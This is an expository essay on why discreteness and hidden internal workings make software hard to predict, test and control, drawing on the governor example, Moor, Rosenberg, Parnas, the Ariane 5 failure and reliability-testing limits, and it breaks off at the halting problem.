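# Why the discrete, hidden workings of computer systems make them hard to understand and to steer

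## States, hidden workings and what it means to understand a computer system

Unlike most older machines, computer systems move between separate states, so a small change can have a large effect, and most of what they do is hidden from the people who use, oversee or even build them. Both features make it harder to predict what a system will do and to change it deliberately. These features apply as much to the ordinary software in banks, engines and airline offices as to trained models, the programs behind current AI, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training on data rather than from rules people wrote.

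### The governor and its replacement

A centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle that carries two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the throttle, so less steam gets in and the engine slows. When the engine slows too far, the weights drop and the throttle opens again.

In *Physicality and Comprehensibility* (2017), Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin used the centrifugal governor to show what is lost when software replaces physical mechanisms. He recalled seeing a picture of a governor as a child and immediately understanding how it worked, since a rock on a string is enough to demonstrate the force involved. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Centrifugal Governor* exhibit, visitors act as the engine by turning a handle, and when they suddenly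 speed up, they see the throttle valve partly close.

The software version has much more in it. One piece of code reads a speed sensor, discards the false signals that a flickering electrical contact produces (programmers call this debouncing) and averages the last several readings. Another moves the fuel valve, which requires a figure for how fast to move it and perhaps a reading of its current position. There is probably also some hysteresis, a deliberate lag that keeps the valve from reacting to every small wobble in speed. All of this is ordinary to a programmer, but none of it is visible, and as Bellovin points out, neither ordinary citizens nor the legislators who may want to regulate such a device can sense what is happening in it.

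Manufacturers still had good reasons to switch. According to the textbook *Theory of Machines and Mechanisms*, electronic governors regulate more finely and cost less than all-mechanical ones, and an operator can reset the target speed at will.

Seeing a machine's parts is also not enough to understand it. Trinks (1919) complained in *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers* that, after more than a century of governors, the knowledge of them among designing and operating engineers was still "very incomplete". Governors are hard to understand partly because of how they behave over time. A governor that is too sensitive over-corrects, so the engine's speed keeps swinging above and below its mean, a fault that CodeCogs' *Engine Governors* calls hunting. A child can see which way the arms move without knowing whether the engine will settle. Visible parts do give people a place to start, because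 someone standing beside a hunting engine can watch the arms rise and fall and guess where the trouble is.

### States, transitions and programs

A simple software governor is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It works like a thermostat described in *Introduction to Embedded Systems* (Lee and Seshia, 2015), which is set to 20 degrees but runs the heater until the room reaches 22, then keeps it off until the room cools to 18. Suppose an engine should run at 100 revolutions a minute, and the program cuts the fuel above 102 and restores it below 98.

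| State now | Speed reading (input) | Next state | Command to the valve (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | above 102 | Cut | close |
| Feeding | 102 or below | Feeding | none |
| Cut | below 98 | Feeding | open |
| Cut | 98 or above | Cut | none |

At exactly 100 revolutions the valve may be open or shut, and the reading alone cannot settle which. It depends on whether the engine last came down from 102 or up from 98, and the program has to have stored that fact. A system's state is everything it has stored at one moment that affects what it will do next; Lee and Seshia call it "a summary of the past". A transition is a move from one state to another. If s(n) stands for the state at step n, x(n) for the input and y(n) for the output, one equation covers the whole machine:

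(s(n+1), y(n)) = update(s(n), x(n))

The program is the set of instructions that determines the update function, which here is the four rows of the table. Anyone who has the table, the current state and the future inputs can work out everything the governor will do.

The state space is the set of all states a system could be in. This program's state space has only two members, but it grows quickly as the program stores more. If the program averages each new reading with the three before it, it must store those three. If each can take 1,000 values, there are 2 × 1,000³, or two billion, possible combinations. Even an early computer had far more states. Alan Turing put the number at about 2^165,000 for the computer he used at Manchester around 1950.

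A specification states what the system is supposed to do, for instance "keep the engine between 97 and 103 revolutions a minute". A program can run exactly as written and still break its specification. If the valve closes slowly or the engine is heavy, the speed may pass 103 before the cut in fuel takes effect, and the table would not reveal this because it does not describe the engine. Specifications in ordinary language also leave gaps. Lee and Seshia's informal description of a counter for cars in a garage, for example, did not cover a car leaving when the count was already zero. The formal model had to cover this case (the count stays at zero), and an engineer can then ask whether anyone wanted that behaviour. Even a small omission in the model can cause errors. If the rule for adding a car does not check that no car is leaving at the same moment, the count goes wrong whenever two cars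 pass each other at the gate.

### Discreteness and hidden workings are separate features

A discrete system jumps between separate states, with nothing meaningful in between. In a continuous system, you can keep the change in output as small as you like by making the change in input small enough. The flyball governor is continuous because slightly more speed moves the arms slightly further out and the throttle slightly further shut. The software governor leaves the fuel on at a reading of 102.0 and shuts it off at 102.1. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described discrete-state machines as moving "by sudden jumps or clicks", but added that strictly no such machines exist, since everything really moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off. It is convenient to ignore such intermediate positions, and computer engineers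 go to great lengths to make it safe to do so.

Hidden workings are the internal states and steps that the person concerned cannot observe, whether or not anyone meant to hide them. Concealment is the narrower case in which someone deliberately uses hidden workings to deceive.

A machine can be discrete or hidden without being both. Turing imagined a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. The wheel is discrete, and it is also mostly hidden if an observer can see only the lamp. When the lamp is dark, the wheel could be in either of two positions, and a newcomer cannot tell which. The same wheel behind glass would still be discrete but no longer hidden. A flyball governor inside a steel case, by contrast, is hidden but moves continuously.

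Discreteness on its own can make prediction easier. Turing noted that in the physical world tiny errors can grow without limit, so that shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Errors do not grow this way in a discrete-state machine. Someone who knows its current state and its transition table can calculate any number of steps ahead, and even for a real physical machine, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now yields reasonably accurate knowledge of it later. Prediction becomes hard when the state is hidden or when there are too many states to calculate with.

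### Moor's three kinds of invisibility

In 1985, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, called the hidden workings of computers the "invisibility factor". He wrote in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that a person may know a computer's inputs and outputs well but be "only dimly aware of the internal processing". He divided the factor into three kinds, which differ in who is unaware of what is hidden.

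Invisible abuse is deliberate concealment. In Moor's example, a bank programmer notices that interest calculations usually leave a fraction of a cent after rounding, and instructs the computer to pay those fractions into his own account. Each sum is too small for a customer to notice, but if the leftover averages half a cent, a million accounts yield $5,000 every time the bank credits interest. Moor conceded that this is ordinary stealing, but because a computer carries it out, it may easily go unnoticed by anyone without access to the program or to sophisticated accounting software.

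Invisible values can enter a program without any crime, because a programmer, like a builder, has to settle many details that the plans leave open. American Airlines promoted a reservation service, SABRE, that sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. A rival, Braniff, sued, claiming that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties. Even without that bias, somebody would have to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many flights to fit on one screen, and each decision favours someone. Programmers sometimes make such choices without noticing. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trained on a simulator that could produce one malfunction leading to another, but not several independent malfunctions at once, which is what they faced in the 1979 accident.

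Moor found the third kind, invisible complex calculation, the most disturbing. In 1976, for example, mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They broke the problem into thousands of cases and ran computers on them for more than a thousand hours. Anyone can read the program and check any particular step, but nobody can check every step.

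Only this last example shows a limit that access to the program would not remove. An auditor with the bank's program could find the diverted fractions, and a rival with SABRE's code could find the bias, so much of what Moor called invisible is hidden because people are not allowed to look or do not take the trouble. Moor did not want to eliminate this invisibility. People buy computers so that they do not have to inspect every transaction, though this also leaves them vulnerable. He thought computers could help, since they are good at finding hidden information, but only if someone first knew where to look.

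### What "understanding" can mean

Understanding the governor's software can mean being able to predict its output, explain it, tell when to trust it, or change it without breaking it. A person may be able to do one of these without being able to do another.

Ronni Rosenberg separated most of these meanings in her master's thesis at MIT, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980). She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on how someone uses it and the criteria by which they judge it, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system alone. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. On this view, the claim that nobody can understand a system is incomplete until we know who has tried to understand it and for what purpose.

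The most direct way to check an output is to redo the work by hand, but this is rarely practical. Rosenberg quotes John Kemeny, a computing pioneer and president of Dartmouth, who thought it a poor use of time to spend a week on what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg preferred to rely on a theory of the system's behaviour. Her example is MACSYMA, a large program for solving calculus problems. Most of its users knew nothing of its code, but they knew calculus, so they could often see when an answer was wrong, though this would not tell them which line of code to repair.

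Understanding how a machine works and being able to predict its behaviour do not always go together. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would know little about what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He also wrote that machines he understood perfectly well surprised him "with great frequency", because he had not done enough of the calculation or had done it carelessly.

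In Rosenberg's view, even the most thorough testing does not settle whether a system can be trusted, because that depends on what happens when it fails. A level of reliability that is adequate for booking seats is not enough for military command. Changing a system safely requires an even better understanding of it. Users may know a system well enough to rely on it in normal service but not nearly well enough to risk altering it, and Rosenberg put the US Social Security Administration's computer system in that class.

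Rosenberg also insisted that a computer system includes the people who design, maintain and use it. She disagreed with Butler Lampson, a prominent researcher at Xerox, who held that the program text completely defines the system. Lampson's view is adequate for asking what the program will do with a given input, but not for understanding a case like the one Rosenberg describes at the Bank of America. When the bank computerised in the late 1960s, the designers discovered that no complete set of rules governed its work. Staff had settled unusual transactions informally, many of them case by case. The designers had to write rules, which discouraged personal judgement and changed banking there, although nobody had intended to change it. Someone could understand every line of the finished code without learning about the informal judgement that the rules had displaced.

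### Steering

Steering a system means changing what it does in an intended direction, and there are three ways to do it. An operator can enter a new target speed for the governor or shut off the fuel by hand. An engineer can redesign the governor, perhaps by narrowing the gap between 98 and 102. Buyers and regulators can reward or penalise the people responsible, as when a buyer withholds payment because the engine overspeeds or a regulator fines the maker.

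Each route requires a different kind of understanding. The operator needs to know what state the governor is in now and what it will do next, but does not need to read the code. The engineer needs to know what else depends on the numbers she is about to change. The regulator may never see the program, but needs a record of the engine's speed that the maker has not doctored, and a way to tell a software fault from an engine fault.

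Steering a system therefore takes information about its state as well as the power to act on it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave two examples in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signal about the position of his limbs. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can switch it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

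### How the worry developed

Wiener was thinking of programs that learned to play checkers from the record of past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. He thought such techniques left both designers and operators without an effective understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions, and that machines might run too fast for people to understand them in time. In the 1970s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, focused instead on large, old programs, which so many people have altered that they no longer have authors in any useful sense.

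Weizenbaum supervised Rosenberg's thesis, and her main claim follows from his. She argued that the less people understand a system they depend on, the more they have to take it on trust. Five years later, Moor carried the question into ethics, asking what policies a society needs for machines whose operations people cannot see. All four were chiefly concerned with hidden workings. David Parnas, a software engineer, made the most forceful case against discreteness. In 1985 he argued against entrusting missile defence to software, partly because a small error in a discrete system can have a large effect.

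## Why a small change can have a large effect

Parnas wrote the eight short essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) when he resigned from a panel that advised the US missile defence programme on computing. In the first, which is about software in general, he argued that even the most competent programmers cannot avoid serious bugs because software lacks the mathematical continuity on which older branches of engineering depend.

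### Parnas's argument

Parnas divided engineering products into continuous (or analog) systems, discrete systems, and hybrids of the two. For instance, an electrical circuit with a few diodes is a hybrid because it has a handful of operating states and behaves continuously within each of them.

According to Parnas, a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises". An engineer designs the components to stay within their normal operating range, tests that they do, and can then use calculus to predict how the whole system will behave.

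Nothing guarantees that a small change to a discrete system will have a small effect. This did little harm while the discrete systems people built had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Digital computers were the first to have enormous numbers of states. Their hardware stayed manageable because it is built from many copies of very small circuits, so engineers can test one circuit exhaustively and apply the result to every copy. Parnas noted that the design errors engineers find in hardware are usually in the parts that do not repeat.

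Software has little of this repetition. A programmer who needs the same operation in a thousand places normally writes it once and calls it from each of them, so most parts of a large program differ from the rest. Software therefore lacks both protections, because its functions are not continuous and it has far too many distinct states to test. Parnas expected this difference to outlast any improvement in technology. He thought small modules and using logic instead of calculus would help, though neither had yet solved the problem for real systems.

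Computer systems are hard to test because they are discontinuous and also have a vast number of states. A light switch is discontinuous, but it has only two positions to check. A system with a vast number of states would be easier to test if neighbouring states always behaved alike, because a tester could then check a sample of them.

### What continuity guarantees

Parnas described the guarantee this way: "Small changes in inputs will always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs." The guarantee combines two properties that mathematicians treat separately.

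A function f is continuous at x if, for any margin ε, however small, there is some distance δ such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). The definition doesn't limit how small δ may have to be. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) gives the example of the exponential function, e^x, which is continuous everywhere but amplifies errors. Raising x from 20 to 20.01 raises the result by nearly five million.

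Lipschitz continuity supplies the missing limit. A function is K-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K × |x′ − x|

The output changes by at most a constant K times the change in the input. Parnas's word "correspondingly" requires this property, which is stronger than continuity. Unless K is modest, even a continuous system can surprise people, as Turing's example of the electron and the avalanche shows. The usual kinds of neural network are continuous, so the size of K is what matters for them too.

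When an engineer knows K, the most that the output can change per unit of input, each test covers a range of inputs. Suppose analysis of a flyball governor shows that its throttle moves by at most two percentage points for each revolution a minute, and a test at 100 revolutions a minute finds the throttle half open. At any speed between 99 and 101, the opening must then be between 48 and 52 per cent, even though only 100 was tested. Eleven tests, one at each whole number from 95 to 105, determine the opening to within one percentage point throughout that range. The tests do not supply K, so the engineer has to find it by studying the mechanism, which is why Parnas paired testing with mathematical analysis.

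A software governor might cut the fuel abruptly above 102 revolutions. A thousand tests below 102 would all find the fuel on, and none would show that it shuts off at 102.1. This jump is deliberate and is in the specification, so testers know where to look for it, which makes it less dangerous than a jump nobody wrote down.

### A counter that passes 32,767

Many of these jumps come from the way computers store numbers. Sixteen bits, each 0 or 1, can form 2^16, or 65,536, patterns. To include negative numbers, computers usually assign these patterns to the range from −32,768 to 32,767. The largest number is stored as a 0 followed by fifteen 1s. Adding 1 carries through all fifteen 1s and produces a 1 followed by fifteen 0s, the pattern for −32,768.

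Suppose a governor's software counts the engine's revolutions in 16 bits and divides by the minutes elapsed to get the average speed. The engine runs at a steady 100 revolutions a minute.

| Minutes elapsed | True revolutions | Stored count | Calculated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 327 | 32,700 | 32,700 | 100 |
| 328 | 32,800 | −32,736 | −99.8 |

After nearly five and a half hours of correct results, the program suddenly calculates that the engine is running backwards. If it opens the fuel valve whenever the average falls below 98, it will now send fuel to an engine already at full speed. Someone who checked the average every minute for five hours would have seen 300 correct results and no sign of the coming error.

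This counter is technically continuous. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman observe that every program is continuous in a whole-number input, because the only arbitrarily small change to a whole number is no change at all. For whole numbers, it is therefore more useful to ask how large K is. Here, raising the stored count from 32,766 to 32,767 changes the next count from 32,767 to −32,768, so K is 65,535. No two counts can differ by more than that, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible result.

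The programmer could have avoided the jump by capping the count at 32,767. The calculated average would then drift down, to 99.9 after 328 minutes and 82 after 400. It would still be wrong, but someone would have time to notice. The programmer could also have made the program stop with an error when the number no longer fit.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of programming, made Parnas's point more broadly in a 1988 lecture, saying that changes of a single bit "can have the most drastic consequences" (quoted in Danglot, Preux and colleagues, *Correctness Attraction*, 2016). In the 16-bit counter, flipping the last bit changes the number by 1, while flipping the first changes it by 32,768. The number of bits changed does not determine how much the stored value changes.

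### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The chain of events started with a number too large to fit in 16 bits, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One fed the main computer, while the other ran as a backup. Each also ran an alignment program, which establishes the unit's orientation while the rocket is on the pad. The program's results mean nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a countdown halted in its last seconds to resume without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature had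 been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it so the software would stay the same as Ariane 4's.

The alignment program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted this value from a 64-bit format with a very wide range to a 16-bit whole number. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach the 16-bit limit in the time available. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast. In its backup unit, the value passed the limit 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, and the conversion caused an error. As the specification required for any such error, the unit signaled a failure, stored the details in memory and shut down its processor. The active unit, which was running the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later.

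When the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data. The computer then swivelled the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces began to break it up and tore the boosters from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

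This is the kind of surprise Parnas had in mind. The flight was normal while the horizontal bias stayed within 16 bits, and a further small increase made the rocket lose all its guidance. The Ariane 4 flights had run the same code, but only with values below the limit. In a discontinuous system, success below a limit is no evidence about what happens above it.

Design decisions contributed to the loss of the rocket, along with the arithmetic error. An earlier analysis had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. The developers protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board considered the order to shut down the processor the fatal decision. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a spare unit can cover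 because two units rarely break at once. But a spare with the same program has the same design errors. Capping the value would probably have done no harm, because nobody needed the alignment result in flight. The Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data.

The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of complete flights, engineers used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The project should have run the ground test, because discontinuity meant that Ariane 4's record could not replace it.

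### Programs that are continuous after all

Parnas treated discontinuity as a property of software in general. In 2002 the software testing researcher Dick Hamlet examined whether engineers could use continuity in software too. He favoured the idea, but concluded that it was "not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity" in programs with loops. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead looked for a way to prove continuity from the program's text.

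The main obstacle is the conditional statement, which sends the program down one branch or another. A tiny change in the input can switch branches, so it might seem that any program with a conditional must be discontinuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed why this is wrong with the following example:

if x > 2 then x := x/2, else x := −5x + 11

Each branch is a straight line, so each is continuous. A tiny change in x can switch branches only at x = 2, where the first branch gives 2/2 = 1 and the second gives −10 + 11 = 1. Since these values agree, the output doesn't jump, and the whole statement is continuous. The steeper branch changes by 5 for each unit of x, so the statement is 5-Lipschitz. If the programmer had typed 12 instead of 11, the second branch would give 2 at x = 2, and the output would jump by 1.

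Their method builds up from such pieces to whole programs. One continuous step followed by another is continuous. A loop is continuous if each pass through it is, and if passes that a small change adds or removes make no difference to the result. An automatic theorem prover checks whether branches agree at their boundaries, and a programmer has to supply hints for harder loops. Chaudhuri and colleagues tried the method on 13 well-known continuous algorithms, and it proved that 11 of them are continuous. It failed on quicksort, a popular sorting algorithm, so a failed proof does not mean that a program is discontinuous.

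Sorting is a good example of what these proofs establish. The list 3, 8, 5 sorts to 3, 5, 8. If each number changes by at most 1, giving 4, 7, 6, the sorted list becomes 4, 6, 7, and the number in each position has also changed by at most 1. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz however many swaps the program makes. The length of the shortest route through a road network is also Lipschitz. If the length of each of N roads changes by at most a metre, the shortest distance changes by at most N metres.

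The effect of a small change depends on which output someone needs. Lengthening one road slightly may barely change the shortest distance but still send a driver along a completely different route, so the route is not Lipschitz. In the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a budget, the best total value is discontinuous in the items' costs. With a budget of 10 and a single item that costs 10 and is worth 100, the best total is 100. If the item's cost rises to 10.01, the best total falls to zero.

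These results refute the claim that software is never continuous, but they have two limits. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are "rarely continuous", so the method applies to modules within them. They also assume that the computer stores real numbers with infinite precision. Under that assumption no number is too large to store, so a proof of this kind would not have caught the conversion error on Ariane 5.

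### Disturbances that die out

Besides its inputs, a program's code can change when programmers edit it, and its stored values can change when a fault occurs while it is running. If Dijkstra's warning described the normal case, most of these changes would ruin the output. Several groups of researchers have measured how often this happens.

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped a statement or a single machine-level instruction. They edited only code that the programs' tests ran, and counted an edit as harmless if the new version compiled and passed every test. On average, 36.8% of the edits were harmless, and the lowest rate was 21.2%.

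Weak tests could explain such figures, because a test that checks little will pass a broken program. To examine this, Schulte and colleagues included small sorting programs whose tests ran every line, and these still tolerated 26.7% of edits. The larger programs, whose tests covered only about 38% of the code, tolerated 43.7%. Weak tests may account for some of the difference. The researchers also checked 35 harmless variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, and another ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter. Many different programs can meet the same specification, and a random edit often turns one into another.

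Langdon and Petke (2017), in *Software is Not Fragile*, tried every simple change to the executed code in programs written in C and two related languages. Up to 89% of the changed versions that compiled ran without error, and a few were improvements.

Danglot and colleagues tested Dijkstra's claim more directly by disturbing values while programs ran. They took ten short Java programs whose output they could check completely. In one experiment they added 1 to a single whole number per run, covering every place in the code and every moment at which the program used one. In another they flipped a single true-or-false value. Of 2,917,701 disturbed runs, 67.76% still gave a correct output, but the results varied widely between programs, as these five show.

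| Program | Correct after adding 1 to a number | Correct after flipping true and false |
|---|---|---|
| canny (finds edges in images) | 94% | 72% |
| quicksort (sorts numbers) | 77% | 47% |
| zip (compresses text) | 76% | 0.8% |
| linreg (fits a linear model to data) | 47% | 0.04% |
| md5 (computes a short fingerprint of a text) | 29% | 1% |

Flipping a true-or-false value usually does more damage because these values often decide which branch the program takes. The low figure for md5 also fits its purpose, since programmers design such fingerprints to change completely when a text changes even slightly.

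Some disturbances are harmless because the program has several ways to reach the right answer. Quicksort, for example, picks one item to divide the list around, and it sorts the list correctly whichever item it picks. Other disturbances are harmless only by luck. The zip program's decompressor sets up a dictionary with 256 entries. Raising that number by one adds an entry that the program never uses. Lowering it by one removes the last entry, which holds the letter ÿ. This broke six tasks, all on texts that contained that letter. A tester who never tried a text with ÿ would have found both changes harmless.

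William Langdon has proposed that disturbances disappear because most steps in a computation lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, and nobody can tell from the 8 which pair was added, so an error that turns one pair into the other does not change the result. Multiplying by zero erases any error in the other number. The more steps there are between an error and the output, the more chances it has to vanish.

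*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how disturbances spread through programs that a computer had bred by random variation and selection to produce the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Langdon replaced intermediate values with random ones 9,743,720 times, and 99.7% of the outputs did not change. The effect of a disturbance shrank exponentially with depth, falling a hundredfold over 14 to 23 nested steps. This result is weak evidence about software that people write, because the bred programs grew over a thousand generations with no size limit and accumulated much code that had no influence on the result. In the smallest of the ten programs, about 7.5% of the places Langdon disturbed affected at least one output, compared with 0.03% in the most tolerant program.

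The same loss of information hides faults. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, noted that changes deep within software typically have no effect and are "invisible externally". A fault can pass every test because its effects disappear before they reach the output, yet a different input may expose it. Langdon estimated that to detect most errors in the bred Fibonacci programs, a tester would have to check values within five to seven levels of each error.

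### What remains of Parnas's claim

Parnas's premise was too broad, because some of the most common programs are continuous. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman proved this partly with the mathematics of slopes, which Parnas thought did not help with software. The experiments also contradict the view that most small errors in software are disastrous.

Parnas's argument does not depend on that picture, though. He was concerned with what an engineer can rule out before a system goes into service, whereas the experiments measure how often a random disturbance does harm. Even if 99 changes in 100 are harmless, someone still has to find the harmful one, and cannot identify it by its size. A few tests are enough to check a continuous mechanism with a known K over a whole range of inputs. For software, someone must first prove that a module has such a bound, and then check that the numbers in the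 real machine stay within the range that the proof assumes.

Engineers cannot make all software continuous, because people want many of the jumps. A login program must reject a password with one wrong character, and a governor with a cut-off speed must cut the fuel at that speed. Engineers can choose where the jumps go and soften those that serve no purpose, for example by capping a counter. To do this, they must know where the jumps are, which is why the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and to verify the range of every internal variable.

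## Why testing and calculation run out, and what proof adds

The most direct way to verify a variable's range is to run the program through every state it can reach and check the variable's value in each. This is impossible for most programs because the number of states grows far faster than the size of the program.

### How states multiply

Each bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so n bits have 2^n. Engineers call this growth "state explosion". A program that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in 72 minutes. If the program takes two such numbers, the same computer needs about 585,000 years.

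Timing also multiplies the possibilities. When two processes (programs running at the same time) share a computer, the computer switches between them, and the order of their steps can differ from one run to the next. Suppose each process has ten steps. Choosing which ten of the twenty places go to the first process determines the whole order, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orders. A third process of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

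The order of steps matters when processes share data. For example, a garage might have two entrances, with a program at each that adds arriving cars to a shared count. Each program reads the count, adds 1 to its own copy and writes the result back. If the count is 40 and both programs read it before either writes, both write 41, and the final count is 41 instead of 42. These six steps can run in 20 possible orders, and the count is right only in the two where one program finishes before the other starts. Cars seldom arrive at both entrances in the same fraction of a millisecond, so weeks of testing might not expose the fault. A tester who sees it once may be unable to reproduce it, because she controls the inputs but not the order of the steps.

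### How long a test would have to run

Testers don't have to try every state if an estimated probability of failure is enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing such an estimate requires for life-critical systems. Engineers typically required these systems to have a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 on missions of one to ten hours.

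Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start. Its failures look random because the outside world supplies a varying stream of inputs, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault. Let p be the probability that a single input causes a failure, and K the number of inputs per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

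Components that fail at a constant average rate follow the same exponential formula, which allowed Butler and Finelli to use the standard theory of life testing. Testers run n copies of the system, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. If μ is the mean time to failure, the expected length of the test is

D = μ × r/n

If a system has a 10^-9 probability of failing over ten hours, its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. Running ten copies at once would shorten the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would shorten it to 114 years. These figures are optimistic because one failure is very weak statistical evidence and because budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

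Programmers normally repair each fault they find, so it might be quicker to measure how fast a program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, which recorded how often programs failed after each repair. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The best-fitting line implies that each further repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

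If this program has to meet the 10^-9 target in an aircraft that supplies ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, and the probability of failure per input can be at most 2.8 × 10^-15. According to the fitted line, the program would reach this level once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates hold only if the trend continues to failure rates a hundred billion times lower than any in the data.

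Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. This would avoid the weakness of Ariane 5, whose backup unit ran the same software as the active one. If each version fails on a fraction p of inputs, say one in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in a trillion. Testers could establish this fairly easily, because they would only have to measure p.

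Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently, because programming errors come from human reasoning and separate teams can make the same mistake. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Seeing no joint failures would not have proved independence either. If a joint failure occurs once in 10^7 hours, testers could run the versions for a century and probably never see one.

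Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the reliability target or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest" (Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). A life-critical program may well meet the 10^-9 target, but testing cannot distinguish it from one that falls short by a factor of a thousand.

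### Systems that are small or slow enough

The test time depends on how many inputs a mission contains, so a slow system needs less testing. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same 10^-9 target if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often inputs arrive | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
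| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They did not think this helped much. Flight control software takes about ten inputs a second or more, and a slower system usually does more work on each input, so its tests take longer.

Testers can try every possible input if a system has few of them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, described tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. Each processor core ran and checked 320 cases a second, comparing every answer with an executable specification. Ashmore estimated that 32 cores could cover every combination of three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags within a day. There are 2^27, or 134 million, combinations, which would take under four hours at that rate. Adding a fourth 8-bit integer would raise the time to 39 days, and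 a fifth would raise it to 27 years.

Exhaustively testing part of the input range is sometimes enough. If a safety monitor should shut down a plant for only a few million combinations of readings, engineers can test all of them, although this won't show whether the monitor also shuts the plant down needlessly. Many systems also have less demanding reliability targets than an aircraft. Ashmore noted that 4.61 million successful tests can justify a claim, with 99% confidence, that a program fails at most once in a million uses. This requires tests that resemble real use and an automatic way to check the answers. For a system that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considered barely plausible.

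These replies work for small programs whose output depends only on the current input, so they narrow Butler and Finelli's conclusion without overturning it. The software governor's output also depends on whether it is already feeding fuel, so a tester has to try each speed in both states. Storing more information multiplies the number of combinations to test, and a tester who cannot see what the program has stored may not know which ones remain.

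### What no program can decide

Instead of running a program, an engineer could have another program read its text and calculate what it will do. A result that goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936 limits this approach. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will ever finish.

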